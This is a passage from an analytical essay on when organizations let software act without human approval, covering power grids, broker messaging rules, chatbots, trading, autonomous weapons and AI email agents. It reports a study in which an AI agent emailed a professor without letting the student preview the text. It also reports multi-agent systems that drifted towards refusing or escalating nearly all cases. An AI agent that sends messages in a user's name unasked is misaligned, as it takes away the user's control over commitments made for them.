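After the cascade, the panel recommended more automation, with better checks, rather than human approval before plants disconnect. It asked grid operators to automate the switching of shunt reactors, verify the protection settings at power plants and update defence plans so that they respond to rapid voltage changes.

Automatic switching of reactors is an established technique. Local controllers connect or disconnect them when voltage crosses set limits, and France's grid operator uses such controllers on about half of its reactors. In Sweden in 2022, a fault near a transformer lasted seven seconds, which is very long for a grid. According to EPRI, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. Engineers have to design these schemes carefully, because devices that switch too often or all at once can cause abnormal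 voltages.

Spain is also making voltage control more automatic. Red Eléctrica (2025) authorized the first wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power to real-time voltage targets. Plants have to demonstrate that they can do this to qualify, and the service is due to begin on 1 January 2026. A revised grid plan from MITECO, Spain's ministry for energy and the environment, adds four electronic compensators, which help stabilize voltage, and eight reactors that allow finer control than ordinary ones.

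These measures give machines more authority, but they rely on specified targets and limits that engineers can test before use. The learned systems at ERCOT and in CIGRE's examples mainly forecast, detect or advise. Grid operators trust fixed, tested rules rather than machines in general. The blackout shows how much this approach depends on the testing. Many plants had settings that nobody had properly checked against the needs of the grid. Load shedding met its requirements, but those requirements did not cover a fast rise in voltage.

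## Which messages may software send without a person's approval?

When a relay cuts power to a street, the power company's software may text the customers there without anyone approving the message. Companies also let software send receipts, delivery updates and answers to complaints. Organizations reserve only certain kinds of message for people, mostly those where people have decided little before the software starts writing.

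| Kind of message | What people settle in advance | Who usually approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt or alert | The wording and the event that triggers it | Nobody, once the template is in use |
| Marketing email | The whole text, except details such as names | A manager, once for all recipients |
| Chatbot reply | Topics, reference material and permitted actions | Often nobody |
| Email in an employee's name | Little beyond the employee's request | The employee, each time |
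| Public statement | Little, unless it only reports data | Managers, each time |

The channel matters much less than the content of the message. A shop may let software email receipts unchecked, but have a lawyer review a letter to an injured customer before it goes out from the same account.

### Receipts and marketing

When a customer pays, software fills in a receipt template with the product, price and date. A person who had to approve each receipt would have almost nothing to judge. If the price is wrong, the error is probably in the shop's data, and the reviewer couldn't detect it by reading the receipt.

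The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has unusually explicit rules on brokers' messages. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) treats factual messages that software generates by itself, such as account balances, price alerts and transaction receipts, as a separate category. Most of these would not need advance approval anyway, because the rules exempt messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote a product.

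A registered principal (a qualified supervisor) must normally approve a broker's written marketing message before it goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which the firm can supervise in other ways, such as by checking a sample later.

Stricter review makes sense for a mass mailing because the cost is spread over many copies and an error in the text would reach every recipient. If a review costs $50 and the message goes to 10,000 people, the review costs half a cent per copy. Once the principal has approved the text, software can send every copy without asking again.

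Many messages still break the rules after a person has approved them. Brokers must file some of their marketing with FINRA, and a principal at the firm has to approve it first. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms filed after first use and found 10% of them noncompliant. Among the 4,501 filed before first use, the share was 24%. Most of those failures came from firms in their first year, whose filings broke the rules 69% of the time. A principal's approval is therefore weak evidence that a message is sound, though these figures don't measure how much the approval helped, because nobody knows what the error rates would have been without it.

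### Chatbots

A customer-service chatbot writes a new reply to each message, so no one can approve the wording in advance. Having a person approve each reply would make customers wait, and much of the chatbot's purpose is to answer quickly. Companies instead choose the topics the chatbot may handle, the documents it uses and the actions it may take.

Several companies have published figures for how much their chatbots do:

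- At Airbnb, AI resolved about 40% of all customer support issues without a person in the third quarter of 2026, up from 33% a quarter earlier, according to analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026).
- Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has reported that its assistant handled two-thirds of customer chats when it launched in 2024. By the third quarter of 2025 Klarna put the assistant's work at that of 853 staff, as CX Dive reported.
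- Zendesk's chief executive says that AI does up to 90% of the company's customer service, according to Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. Zendesk sells customer-service software, so it has an interest in a high number.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. They probably also understate how many messages go out without approval. A chatbot that fails to solve a problem and passes the customer to a person has usually already sent several replies that nobody approved.

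Chatbots can also make commitments on a company's behalf. Airbnb's chatbot lets customers cancel a reservation or change its dates, according to the company's remarks in CXM's *Airbnb's AI Speeds Customer Service, Boosts Profits, Plans for Real World Impact*. A cancellation can cost a host a week's income, but the booking terms normally determine the refund, so the chatbot controls the wording of its messages and has little effect on the money. Similarly, an execution algorithm can time an order but must stay below a maximum price. The arrangement is less safe when a chatbot misstates the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice.

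Under the brokerage rules, a chatbot's exchange with a single investor probably counts as correspondence, while a standard answer that reaches more than 25 retail investors in a month is probably a retail communication, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*. So a chatbot that improvises may need less advance approval than one that repeats itself, although an improvised answer is surely more likely to be wrong. The rules classify messages by the number of recipients, and they date from a time when a person wrote each letter. Firms still have duties after a message is sent. The practices described in FINRA's *Communications with the Public* include supervising AI-generated chatbot messages and keeping records of the chats.

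### Public statements

In November 2025 the Associated Press published a story about Klarna's quarterly results and credited it to Automated Insights, a company whose software turns data into text. The story, *Klarna* (2025), reported a loss of 25 cents per share, against the 33 cents analysts had expected, and revenue of $903 million, against an expected $887.9 million. One would expect a person to check anything addressed to the whole public, but the credit line doesn't show whether an editor reviewed the story before publication.

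Software can write sentences like these by comparing two numbers and choosing between "surpassed" and "fell short of", so the story is built much like a receipt even though it has a large audience.

The story also repeated Klarna's forecast of $1.07 billion to $1.08 billion in revenue for the next quarter. The news agency was only copying the figure, but Klarna was telling investors what it expected to earn, and a company would normally want its executives to approve such a statement before publication. The same figure can therefore need careful approval at the organization it commits and very little at one that only reports it.

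### Emails in a person's name

An email from a named employee is harder to delegate than any of these. Software writes each one from scratch, and the text may commit the organization to something nobody has decided. If a supplier answers the request to meet on Thursday by asking for a larger order, an agent's friendly reply could sound like agreement. The recipient will also assume that the employee wrote the email or at least stands behind it. A chatbot's replies share some of these features, but the chatbot speaks as the company's assistant and usually covers a narrow range of topics. That may be why companies let chatbots reply freely while agents such as Mistral's Work hold emails for approval.

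People's stated preferences seem at first to contradict this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from each of nine domains of life, with five possible scenarios per domain, which produced 2,601 ratings. Respondents imagined that an AI system could do the whole task and chose how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

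| Domain | Average score |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Communication came second, well above workplace and health tasks. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 25.3% of communication ratings, the highest share of any domain and more than twice that for workplace tasks.

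However, none of the five communication scenarios mentioned sending anything without review. They were drafting messages, translating, summarizing conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service, and the one about emails covered only drafting. Scheduling and customer service do involve contact with other people, and in 76.8% of the open-ended answers about scheduling appointments, respondents asked the AI to carry out the task itself. One respondent wanted the AI to find a time but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

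The domains also overlap. Wheeler and colleagues classified drafting messages about pay and performance reviews as a workplace task, so the communication score excludes some of the most delicate messages. Each scenario received only about 58 ratings, too few to compare kinds of messages reliably.

Trust was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the AI on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. The increase was 0.20 per point for wanting the AI to take the lead and 0.16 for having used AI for the same task before. Expected savings had a small positive association, and worry that life would become less fulfilling had a small negative one. The link with trust isn't very informative, since trusting a system with a task and wanting it to do the task are nearly the same attitude.

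Concern about privacy made no clear difference. Neither did how much the task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about, though one might have expected that to make people more careful.

Pochampally and colleagues tested what the survey had left out. In their experiment with 20 students, OpenClaw sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first. The students rated their trust in the agent after each of five tasks. Trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks.

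In their comments, 18 of the 20 wanted a preview of the email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still thought a safeguard should have stopped the agent until a person had reviewed the text, in case details needed adding or removing. Another found it "scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". When the researchers later asked which safeguards the students wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

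Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the agent does the work acceptably but the user still wishes it had asked first. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in another task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

The researchers attribute the regret to the missing permission rather than to bad writing, and the students' comments support this. But the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 against 4.30 or more for the others. Some of the demand for approval may have come from students who thought the email could have been better. All the students did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so the researchers can't rule out that the order affected the ratings.

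The two studies are compatible if people are happy for an AI to do nearly all the work on an email but want to press "send" themselves. Such a person could choose "a lot" on the survey's scale and still object to what OpenClaw did. Wheeler and colleagues likewise distinguish how much of a task the AI carries out from who has authority over the result. Respondents to their survey explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say in only 8.8% of the free-text answers. That probably underestimates how many people want this, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and did not mention approval.

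### Why organizations may decide differently

Both studies asked individuals about tasks they would delegate for themselves. A student can check an email to a professor in a minute. If a company's chatbot sends 100,000 replies a month, checking each for a minute would take about 1,700 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time employees. That review would also catch more mistakes, so volume alone doesn't justify skipping it. But the company can spread the losses from occasional bad replies over thousands of customers, as a trading firm does with scattered bad orders, while the student is writing to only one professor.

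Organizations differ widely in how much generative AI output they check. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, including chatbot replies before customers saw them. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. Full review was much more common in legal, business and other professional services. Clients of a law firm pay for a lawyer's judgement, so law firms may treat nearly everything they send as a letter in a particular person's name.

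The survey suggests that only a minority of organizations required approval for everything in early 2025, though it covered images and other content as well as messages, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

In July 2026, FINRA proposed moving in the same direction by dropping the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications in advance and letting each firm decide which categories need that approval. One reason is that AI can produce messages so quickly and in such numbers that approving each one is difficult. Some commenters on the existing rule also thought it fit poorly with firms' extensive use of AI to review messages.

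Under FINRA's proposal, a firm would consider how complex the product is, whether the message recommends or promotes something, whether it appears tailored to a particular person, and who prepared it. The medium would be one of eight factors. FINRA would also stop treating interactive posts on social media differently from static ones, partly because the two have become harder to tell apart.

Firms that stopped approving some messages in advance would have to train their staff and monitor what went out, and they would remain responsible for every message, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Firms could also keep approving everything in advance, which FINRA thinks some might find cheaper than designing a new system.

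## Does reversibility explain the pattern?

Perhaps organizations let machines act alone wherever people can undo the mistakes. If mistakes are cheap to undo, correcting the occasional one costs less than having a person approve every action. Suppose a program files documents and puts 2% of them in the wrong folder. If moving a document back takes $1 of someone's time, misfiling costs an average of two cents per document, while asking a person about each one might cost 50 cents. The argument assumes that someone notices the error in time, because a misfiled contract that nobody misses until the day of a lawsuit costs far more than $1.

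### Why keeping options open has value

Economists developed the theory behind this in the 1970s, when they studied decisions that would change land permanently. The classic works are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

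In a simple example with invented numbers, clearing a forest for farming is worth $110 million. Keeping it is worth either $180 million or $20 million, with equal probability, depending on what biologists find there. Keeping the forest is worth $100 million on average, so a planner who only compares averages will clear it. But a planner who can wait for the biologists will keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Waiting is worth (180 + 110) / 2 = $145 million on average, so the planner should wait unless the delay costs more than $35 million.

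In general, with E standing for the average over everything that might happen:

**Value of waiting = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])**

The value of choosing after learning the facts is never negative, because a planner can always make the same choice they would have made before. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

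If the forest could grow back at once and for free, the planner would have no reason to wait, because they could clear it today and restore it when the biologists reported. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reaches the same conclusion for business, that uncertainty does not affect when a firm should make a reversible investment.

But irreversibility alone does not make waiting worthwhile. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. When software asks for approval, it waits briefly to learn what the reviewer knows. Asking before sending an email can help because an employee may know, for example, that a supplier's prices are confidential. Asking before placing one of a fund's hundreds of small orders is less likely to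 help, because the reviewer probably knows less about current prices than the software does.

### Cancelling, offsetting and compensating

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on what people mean by the word. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. At the other extreme, the OECD's *Quasi-option value* mentions that a new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one, and may look the same, though its ecology will differ.

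Cancelling, offsetting and compensating are different ways to remedy a machine's mistake. Cancelling makes an action void, as when an exchange declares that a trade never took place. Offsetting leaves the action in place and adds an opposite one. Compensating means paying the people harmed without undoing the harm, as Air Canada had to do after its chatbot misinformed a passenger.

Trading firms reverse mistakes mainly by offsetting them with an opposite trade. Suppose software buys 10,000 shares by mistake at $50.00 and sells them a moment later at $49.90. The firm loses $1,000 on a $500,000 position, or 0.2%. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that the purchase was a mistake, because the next buyer doesn't care why the firm is selling.

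A message that reveals confidential terms cannot be reversed by sending another. The sender can ask the recipient to delete it, but cannot make the recipient forget what another customer pays. The sender could compensate that customer if the two can agree on what the secret was worth.

Offsetting gets more expensive as positions grow, since selling a large amount pushes the price down. Knight Capital's router built up roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and the firm lost about 7% of that amount, 35 times the rate in the example. Rarely traded shares may have no buyer near the last price. Offsetting is therefore cheap only for small orders in busy markets.

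### When exchanges cancel trades

Cancelling trades gives trading firms only limited protection. US rules allow it for "clearly erroneous" trades, but the test is the trade's price, not the trader's intent. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers off-exchange trades, and the exchanges have similar rules. Where the basic thresholds apply during normal hours, the price must differ from the previous sale by at least 10% for shares that cost up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. If an event affects 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold is 30%. A FINRA officer should normally act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade.

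The mistaken purchase at $50.00 could not qualify, because that was the market price. To reach the 5% threshold, the firm would have had to pay $52.50.

After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges set a much higher threshold. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that as the markets closed that day, officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. She first counted 286 securities. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives a final total of more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, though the NYSE lawyer's letter gave a lower figure of about 15,000 trades. Some of the trades were made at a penny or $100,000 per share because of stub quotes, which dealers post as placeholders and never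 expect anyone to accept.

Many people who sold at terrible prices got nothing back. If a share last traded at $40 before 2:40, the exchanges would cancel a sale at $16 but let one at $17 stand, and the seller would lose $23 per share. Procter & Gamble fell about 37% at its lowest, so the agreement did not help anyone who sold it near the bottom.

Cancelling can also hurt the other side of a trade. A firm might buy shares cheaply on one exchange and immediately sell them on another. If the first exchange then cancels the purchase, the firm has sold shares it doesn't own. FOW reported that fear of this was one reason traders pulled back during the crash, so the possibility of cancellation probably made the crash worse.

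Since 2013, US markets have relied more on price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent price. A $20 share might have bands at $18 and $22. FINRA (2022) argued that the bands could be considered better protection than cancelling trades afterwards, because they prevent potentially erroneous trades "in the first instance". It then largely stopped reviewing trades made in normal hours while bands were in effect. It still reviews some, for example when a new listing starts trading at a badly wrong price.

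Regulators made most US share trades harder to cancel but didn't require a person to approve more of them. If firms let software trade because trades are reversible, that reversibility must come from being able to offset a trade with an opposite one.

### Should trades and emails be in the same category?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another. Executing a financial trade and sending an external email are both among its examples of irreversible tasks, along with deleting a database. It classes drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible.

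A draft differs from a sent email because it hasn't yet affected anyone else. An employee can delete a bad draft before anyone relies on it. Once a supplier has read an email, they may reschedule a delivery or forward the text to a colleague, and the sender has no control over either action.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and would do little harm if they failed. An agent would need explicit confirmation before taking an irreversible or high-consequence action. If part of a task failed, the system could automatically pass it to another agent if it was reversible, but would have to stop or turn to a person if it was both irreversible and critical.

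They also want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks. At these set points in a chain of agents, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

The confirmation rule would stop the software hundreds of times during the fund's share purchase. Tomašev and colleagues are proposing rules for AI agents, so this mismatch with existing trading software doesn't show that they are wrong, but it does mean that their classification can't explain current practice. The classification is accurate if "irreversible" means "impossible to cancel", since firms can rarely cancel a completed trade or a delivered email.

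Whether an action can be easily offset explains the pattern better, but the answer varies within each category. A second email can correct one that moved a meeting to the wrong day. Trading a huge block of rarely traded shares is much harder to offset. Deleting a database is a small problem if last night's backup works and possibly a permanent one if it doesn't.

However, a trading firm can usually tell in advance which orders will be cheap to offset. It can compare the size of an order with the normal trading volume in that share and block orders that are too large. The text of an email provides no comparable number. Whether a sentence reveals a secret depends on what the recipient already knows and on what the company has promised to other people. So if the office worker's agent writes a disastrous email, a simple check can't reliably distinguish it from a harmless one.

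### Irreversible actions that machines take alone

Reversibility alone doesn't decide which actions need approval, since load shedding is automatic even though its effects can't be fully reversed. Operators can reconnect a district, but customers will still have gone hours without power, and a clinic may have had to postpone an operation.

But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because the grid may collapse while someone decides. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy. If a government acts early, it may spend money it can't recover, but the warming that happens during a delay may be permanent too.

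When there is no time to ask, Horvitz's threshold between acting and doing nothing applies. If a collapse would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary disconnection, the relay should disconnect the district whenever the chance of collapse exceeds 1%. Reversibility affects the threshold because it changes the size of each harm. But the harm from an unnecessary disconnection can be irreversible and still much smaller than the harm from a collapse.

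Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects warships against missiles and aircraft that have got past other defences, is a more extreme case. The U.S. Navy says it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, and then assess whether the target was destroyed. If it shoots down the wrong aircraft and kills the pilot, nobody can cancel or offset that, and compensation doesn't undo it.

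The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons let human-supervised systems select and engage targets other than people to protect crewed platforms and installations from "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle.

The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It exempts several kinds of defensive system from the senior-level review that applies to other autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that intercept such attacks on installations by targeting equipment. An article in the defence policy publication War on the Rocks adds that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.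 People exercise judgment when they authorize force before a weapon is deployed.

Approval for a gun like Phalanx covers a situation and a type of target rather than each shot. A trading firm's managers approve an algorithm in much the same way. Reversibility can't explain why the Pentagon reviews some autonomous weapons more strictly than others, because nobody can take back a lethal shot from any of them. The exemption for intercepting attacks goes to systems with a narrow purpose, in situations where people could die if the response were delayed.

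### Emails that could wait a minute

Some messages present the opposite problem. They stay under human control even though software could make them easy to cancel. Mistral's agent, for example, waits until the user approves before it sends an email. An agent could instead hold every email for a minute and send it unless the user objected, which would be level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. During that minute, the email would be easier to cancel than a trade.

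One reason is that a delay doesn't help if nobody learns anything during it. A user who is in a meeting won't look at the held email, and the agent will send it with its mistakes. In the table of invented numbers from the first section, reviewing an email saved $6 on average and cost $2. If the user looks at only one held email in ten, the hold saves an average of 60 cents per email and costs 20 cents, for a net gain of 40 cents, compared with $4 when approval is required. Users also discover many mistakes only when the recipient replies, long after the minute has passed.

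This doesn't justify requiring approval for trivial emails. Suppose an error in a message about a meeting costs only $20, because a second email fixes it. With the same error rates, a review saves 30 cents on average and still costs $2, so the agent should send the message by itself. A developer that still requires approval may be unable to tell trivial emails from harmful ones in advance, and so apply one rule to all of them. Or it may be concerned about harm that a second email doesn't repair, such as damage to the sender's reputation.

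### Are capped losses a better explanation?

A different hypothesis is that organizations let software act alone when they can cap the harm in advance, whether or not anyone can undo it. The table compares the two explanations.

| Action | Cheap to undo? | Harm capped in advance? | Does software act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order in a busy market | Yes, by an opposite trade | Yes, by limits on orders and positions | Yes |
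| Load shedding | No | Mostly, by the size of each block | Yes |
| Missile defence on ships | No | Partly, by range and type of target | Yes, under supervision |
| Receipt | Usually, by a corrected copy | Yes, by the template | Yes |
| Chatbot reply | Sometimes | Partly, by topics and permitted actions | Often |
| Draft of an email | Yes | Yes, because nobody else sees it | Yes |
| Email in an employee's name | Sometimes | No | Usually not |

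Reversibility explains the pattern well for trades, receipts and drafts, but not for load shedding or missile defence, and it gives no clear answer for chatbots and emails. A limit on the possible harm explains more of the cases. It also explains why organizations treat a chatbot, whose topics and actions the company restricts, differently from an agent that writes in an employee's name, even though messages from either can't be taken back.

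The advantage is modest, because there are only seven cases and "capped" can be interpreted loosely. Phalanx can reach only nearby targets, but one of those could be an aircraft with people on board, so the cap on harm is very high. The comparison between acting and waiting explains that case better. A low cap also doesn't guarantee that an organization will let a machine act alone. A fund can't lose more than $1 million on a $1 million share purchase, yet many funds still have a manager choose the shares.

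The two explanations also overlap, because a cheap offset is one way to keep a loss small. A trading firm's loss limit depends on cheap offsets because the firm still holds the shares when the limit stops the software, and the final loss depends on the price it gets for them. Reversibility therefore explains a good part of the contrast between ordinary trades and emails, but very little about power grids or warships.

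If capped harm is the better explanation, we would expect organizations to drop approvals once they can cap what an agent can do, even if its actions still can't be undone. For example, a company might let an agent propose meeting times to a fixed list of colleagues without asking, but not let it write freely to customers. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest capping the value of payments made by agents that have not yet earned trust.

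A cap on losses is easiest to enforce when software can measure the loss as it grows. A trading firm can use market prices to measure its losses every second, but the loss from a bad email may not become clear until a customer doesn't renew a contract months later.

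## Do observability and verifiability explain it?

Trading firms can enforce loss limits because their software measures each loss as it grows. Perhaps, then, organizations give machines authority where they can see what the machines are doing or tell afterwards how well the machines did.

Observability means being able to follow what a system does, either in time to stop it or well enough to reconstruct it later, while verifiability means being able to judge the result. A system can have one without the other. Anyone can read an email before it goes out, but few people could say a month later whether it was the best possible reply. No person can follow each order that trading software places, but the firm counts its profit every day.

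Trading software acts without waiting for permission, while agents need approval to send emails. If human observation were what mattered, the reverse would be true, because emails are easier to observe. One reason for the difference is that an employee can read and approve a short email in twenty seconds, whereas prices move while a trader checks an order. Being easy to observe can therefore count against giving a machine authority, because it makes requiring approval more practical.

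### How monitoring limits a loss

Once a system has started to act, watching it helps mainly when errors repeat or grow. Roughly,

**Loss = loss per hour × hours until someone or something stops the system**

Suppose a chatbot starts quoting an expired discount, which costs the company $200 an hour. If the company finds out in a weekly review, it may lose up to $33,600. If other software compares the chatbot's quotes with the price list and alerts staff within an hour, the company loses up to $200. Monitoring helps much less with a single bad email, because the email has already been sent by the time anyone notices.

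Grid companies rely heavily on telemetry, measurements that equipment sends automatically to a control room. No operator can watch all of it, so software turns some of it into alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) describes two types. A status alarm reports that a device, such as a circuit breaker, has opened or closed. A limit alarm reports that a measurement, such as a line's voltage, has passed a set level. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails contained useful telemetry but didn't work as an alarm.

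### The alarm failure of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. Less than two hours later, a cascade of failures began blacking out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario.

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The program then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring organizations. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same information by checking their screens one at a time, but they had no reason to. FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the operators took the silence to mean that nothing had changed.

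At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and the software, still stalled, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They didn't check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines disconnected after touching trees that had grown too tall, and no alarm sounded. AEP, a neighbouring power company, called FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly disconnected at 14:27, but the operator dismissed the report because his own system showed nothing. Staff at a nuclear plant and two regional grid coordinators also called. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software.

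One of those coordinators, MISO, was supposed to provide a second check on the regional grid. Its software normally estimated the grid's state every five minutes. Around midday an analyst switched off the automatic schedule to fix a data error, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Further data problems followed, and the software was not fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

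The Task Force's simulations showed that the grid was within its safety limits until the first of the three lines failed at 15:05. A working alarm would have given operators about an hour in which they might have prevented the collapse, whereas Spain's operators in 2025 had less than a minute.

But FirstEnergy's relays disconnected the three faulty lines without anyone in the control room knowing. The relays' authority to act alone didn't depend on an operator watching. Operators needed to observe the grid mainly to make their own decisions about what to do next.

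### Why people make poor monitors

Bainbridge (1983) described the operators' problem twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. Citing experiments from around 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for unlikely faults, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, which FirstEnergy lacked. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

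A second difficulty is that companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. An operator then cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. Staff at trading firms similarly watch positions and losses rather than individual orders.

Even the overall picture can mislead, because automatic control may hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak, a controller that pumps harder will keep the level normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

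*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies in three fields, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies persisted. Reliability can even make monitoring worse, because people pay less attention to a machine that has worked well for a long time. They also get less practice at taking over from it.

Watching a general agent's activity log for one mistake in several hundred steps is similar to a control-room operator's job. Approval requests avoid part of the problem because they interrupt the person when a decision is needed, so the person doesn't have to keep watch. This may be one reason developers ask users to approve emails instead of asking them to supervise the agent. But if a request appears for every email, good or bad, users are likely to start ignoring it, as they would a constant alarm.

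### Reconstructing what a system did

Observability also includes finding out afterwards what happened. Engineers could reconstruct FirstEnergy's afternoon almost to the second from logs and recorded calls. AI systems can be harder to investigate. Wilden quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and why. This is one person's judgement, but if correct, it would help explain why utilities use AI mostly to advise.

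In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot pointed out that companies required by EU law to explain an automated decision often don't have the evidence to do so. For example, a lender might refuse a loan because of a credit score from another company's software.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, defines the "Verifiability Gap" as the evidence an auditor would require minus the evidence the organization can still provide, or zero if it can provide enough. Han uses "verifiability" for the ability to explain and reproduce how a system reached a decision, which is a matter of observability. A bank could reconstruct exactly how it decided to refuse a loan and still not know whether the applicant would have repaid.

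In one of four studies of what makes decisions hard to reproduce, Han gave 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios, with the same instructions, to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release reached the same usual decision as the first in every case. Agreement then fell to 29 cases, and different cases changed in the third and fourth releases. Every change was towards caution, such as from buying to holding. A bank that accesses a model over the internet can't prevent such updates. It also can't always control the model's randomness, because one recent Claude model no longer accepts the setting for it.

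Simple statistical software has the same problem. In another study, Han fitted a credit model to 5,808 records of real applicants and then refitted it to 7,745, with the same code and thresholds. The two versions were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed on 23 of 1,937 further applications. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the threshold of 0.55, which turned a refusal into a referral. A bank could reproduce the refusal exactly, but only if it had kept the old version.

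The way developers combine agents also affects the outcome. Han gave the 32 invented cases to a small language model with its randomness set to zero, once as a single agent and once as a system of ten agents that passed reports to each other. Each arrangement made the same decisions every time, but the two agreed in only 16 cases. With normal randomness, decisions became less repeatable as Han went from one agent to five, then more repeatable in some of the larger systems. That increase was misleading because those systems had begun to give almost every case the same answer. With 40 agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, although a single agent had cleared some of them.

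The fourth study used 32 real credit applications, 12 of which the older statistical model had refused. With 50 agents, one small language model refused 30 of the 32, and a somewhat larger one referred 30. A single agent with the randomness set to zero produced the same decisions and the same written record every time, but it approved all 32 applicants, including the 12 the statistical model had refused.

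These samples are small, and most of the tests with many agents used models far weaker than the leading ones. Adding agents also changed several things at once, such as how much text each agent had to read, so Han can't say exactly what caused the loss of discrimination. But the last result shows that a system can be perfectly reproducible and still be useless.

Han argues that an organization can justify delegating only as much authority as its evidence supports, and predicts that delegated authority will level off below what the technology could handle. None of the four studies tests whether organizations behave this way. The prediction seems more plausible for loans, where a refused applicant may be entitled to reasons, than for emails. An email leaves an exact record of what the agent did, and hardly anyone asks an employee to explain why they chose a particular phrase.

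### Which results say something about the work?

Economists have studied verifiability since the 1970s as a problem of how to pay someone whose work the employer can't watch. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked which information should affect that person's pay. In his model, an employer sees a result x, such as profit, but not the worker's effort a. Luck also affects x. The employer might obtain another signal y, such as a supervisor's impression. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y can take the form

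**f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)**

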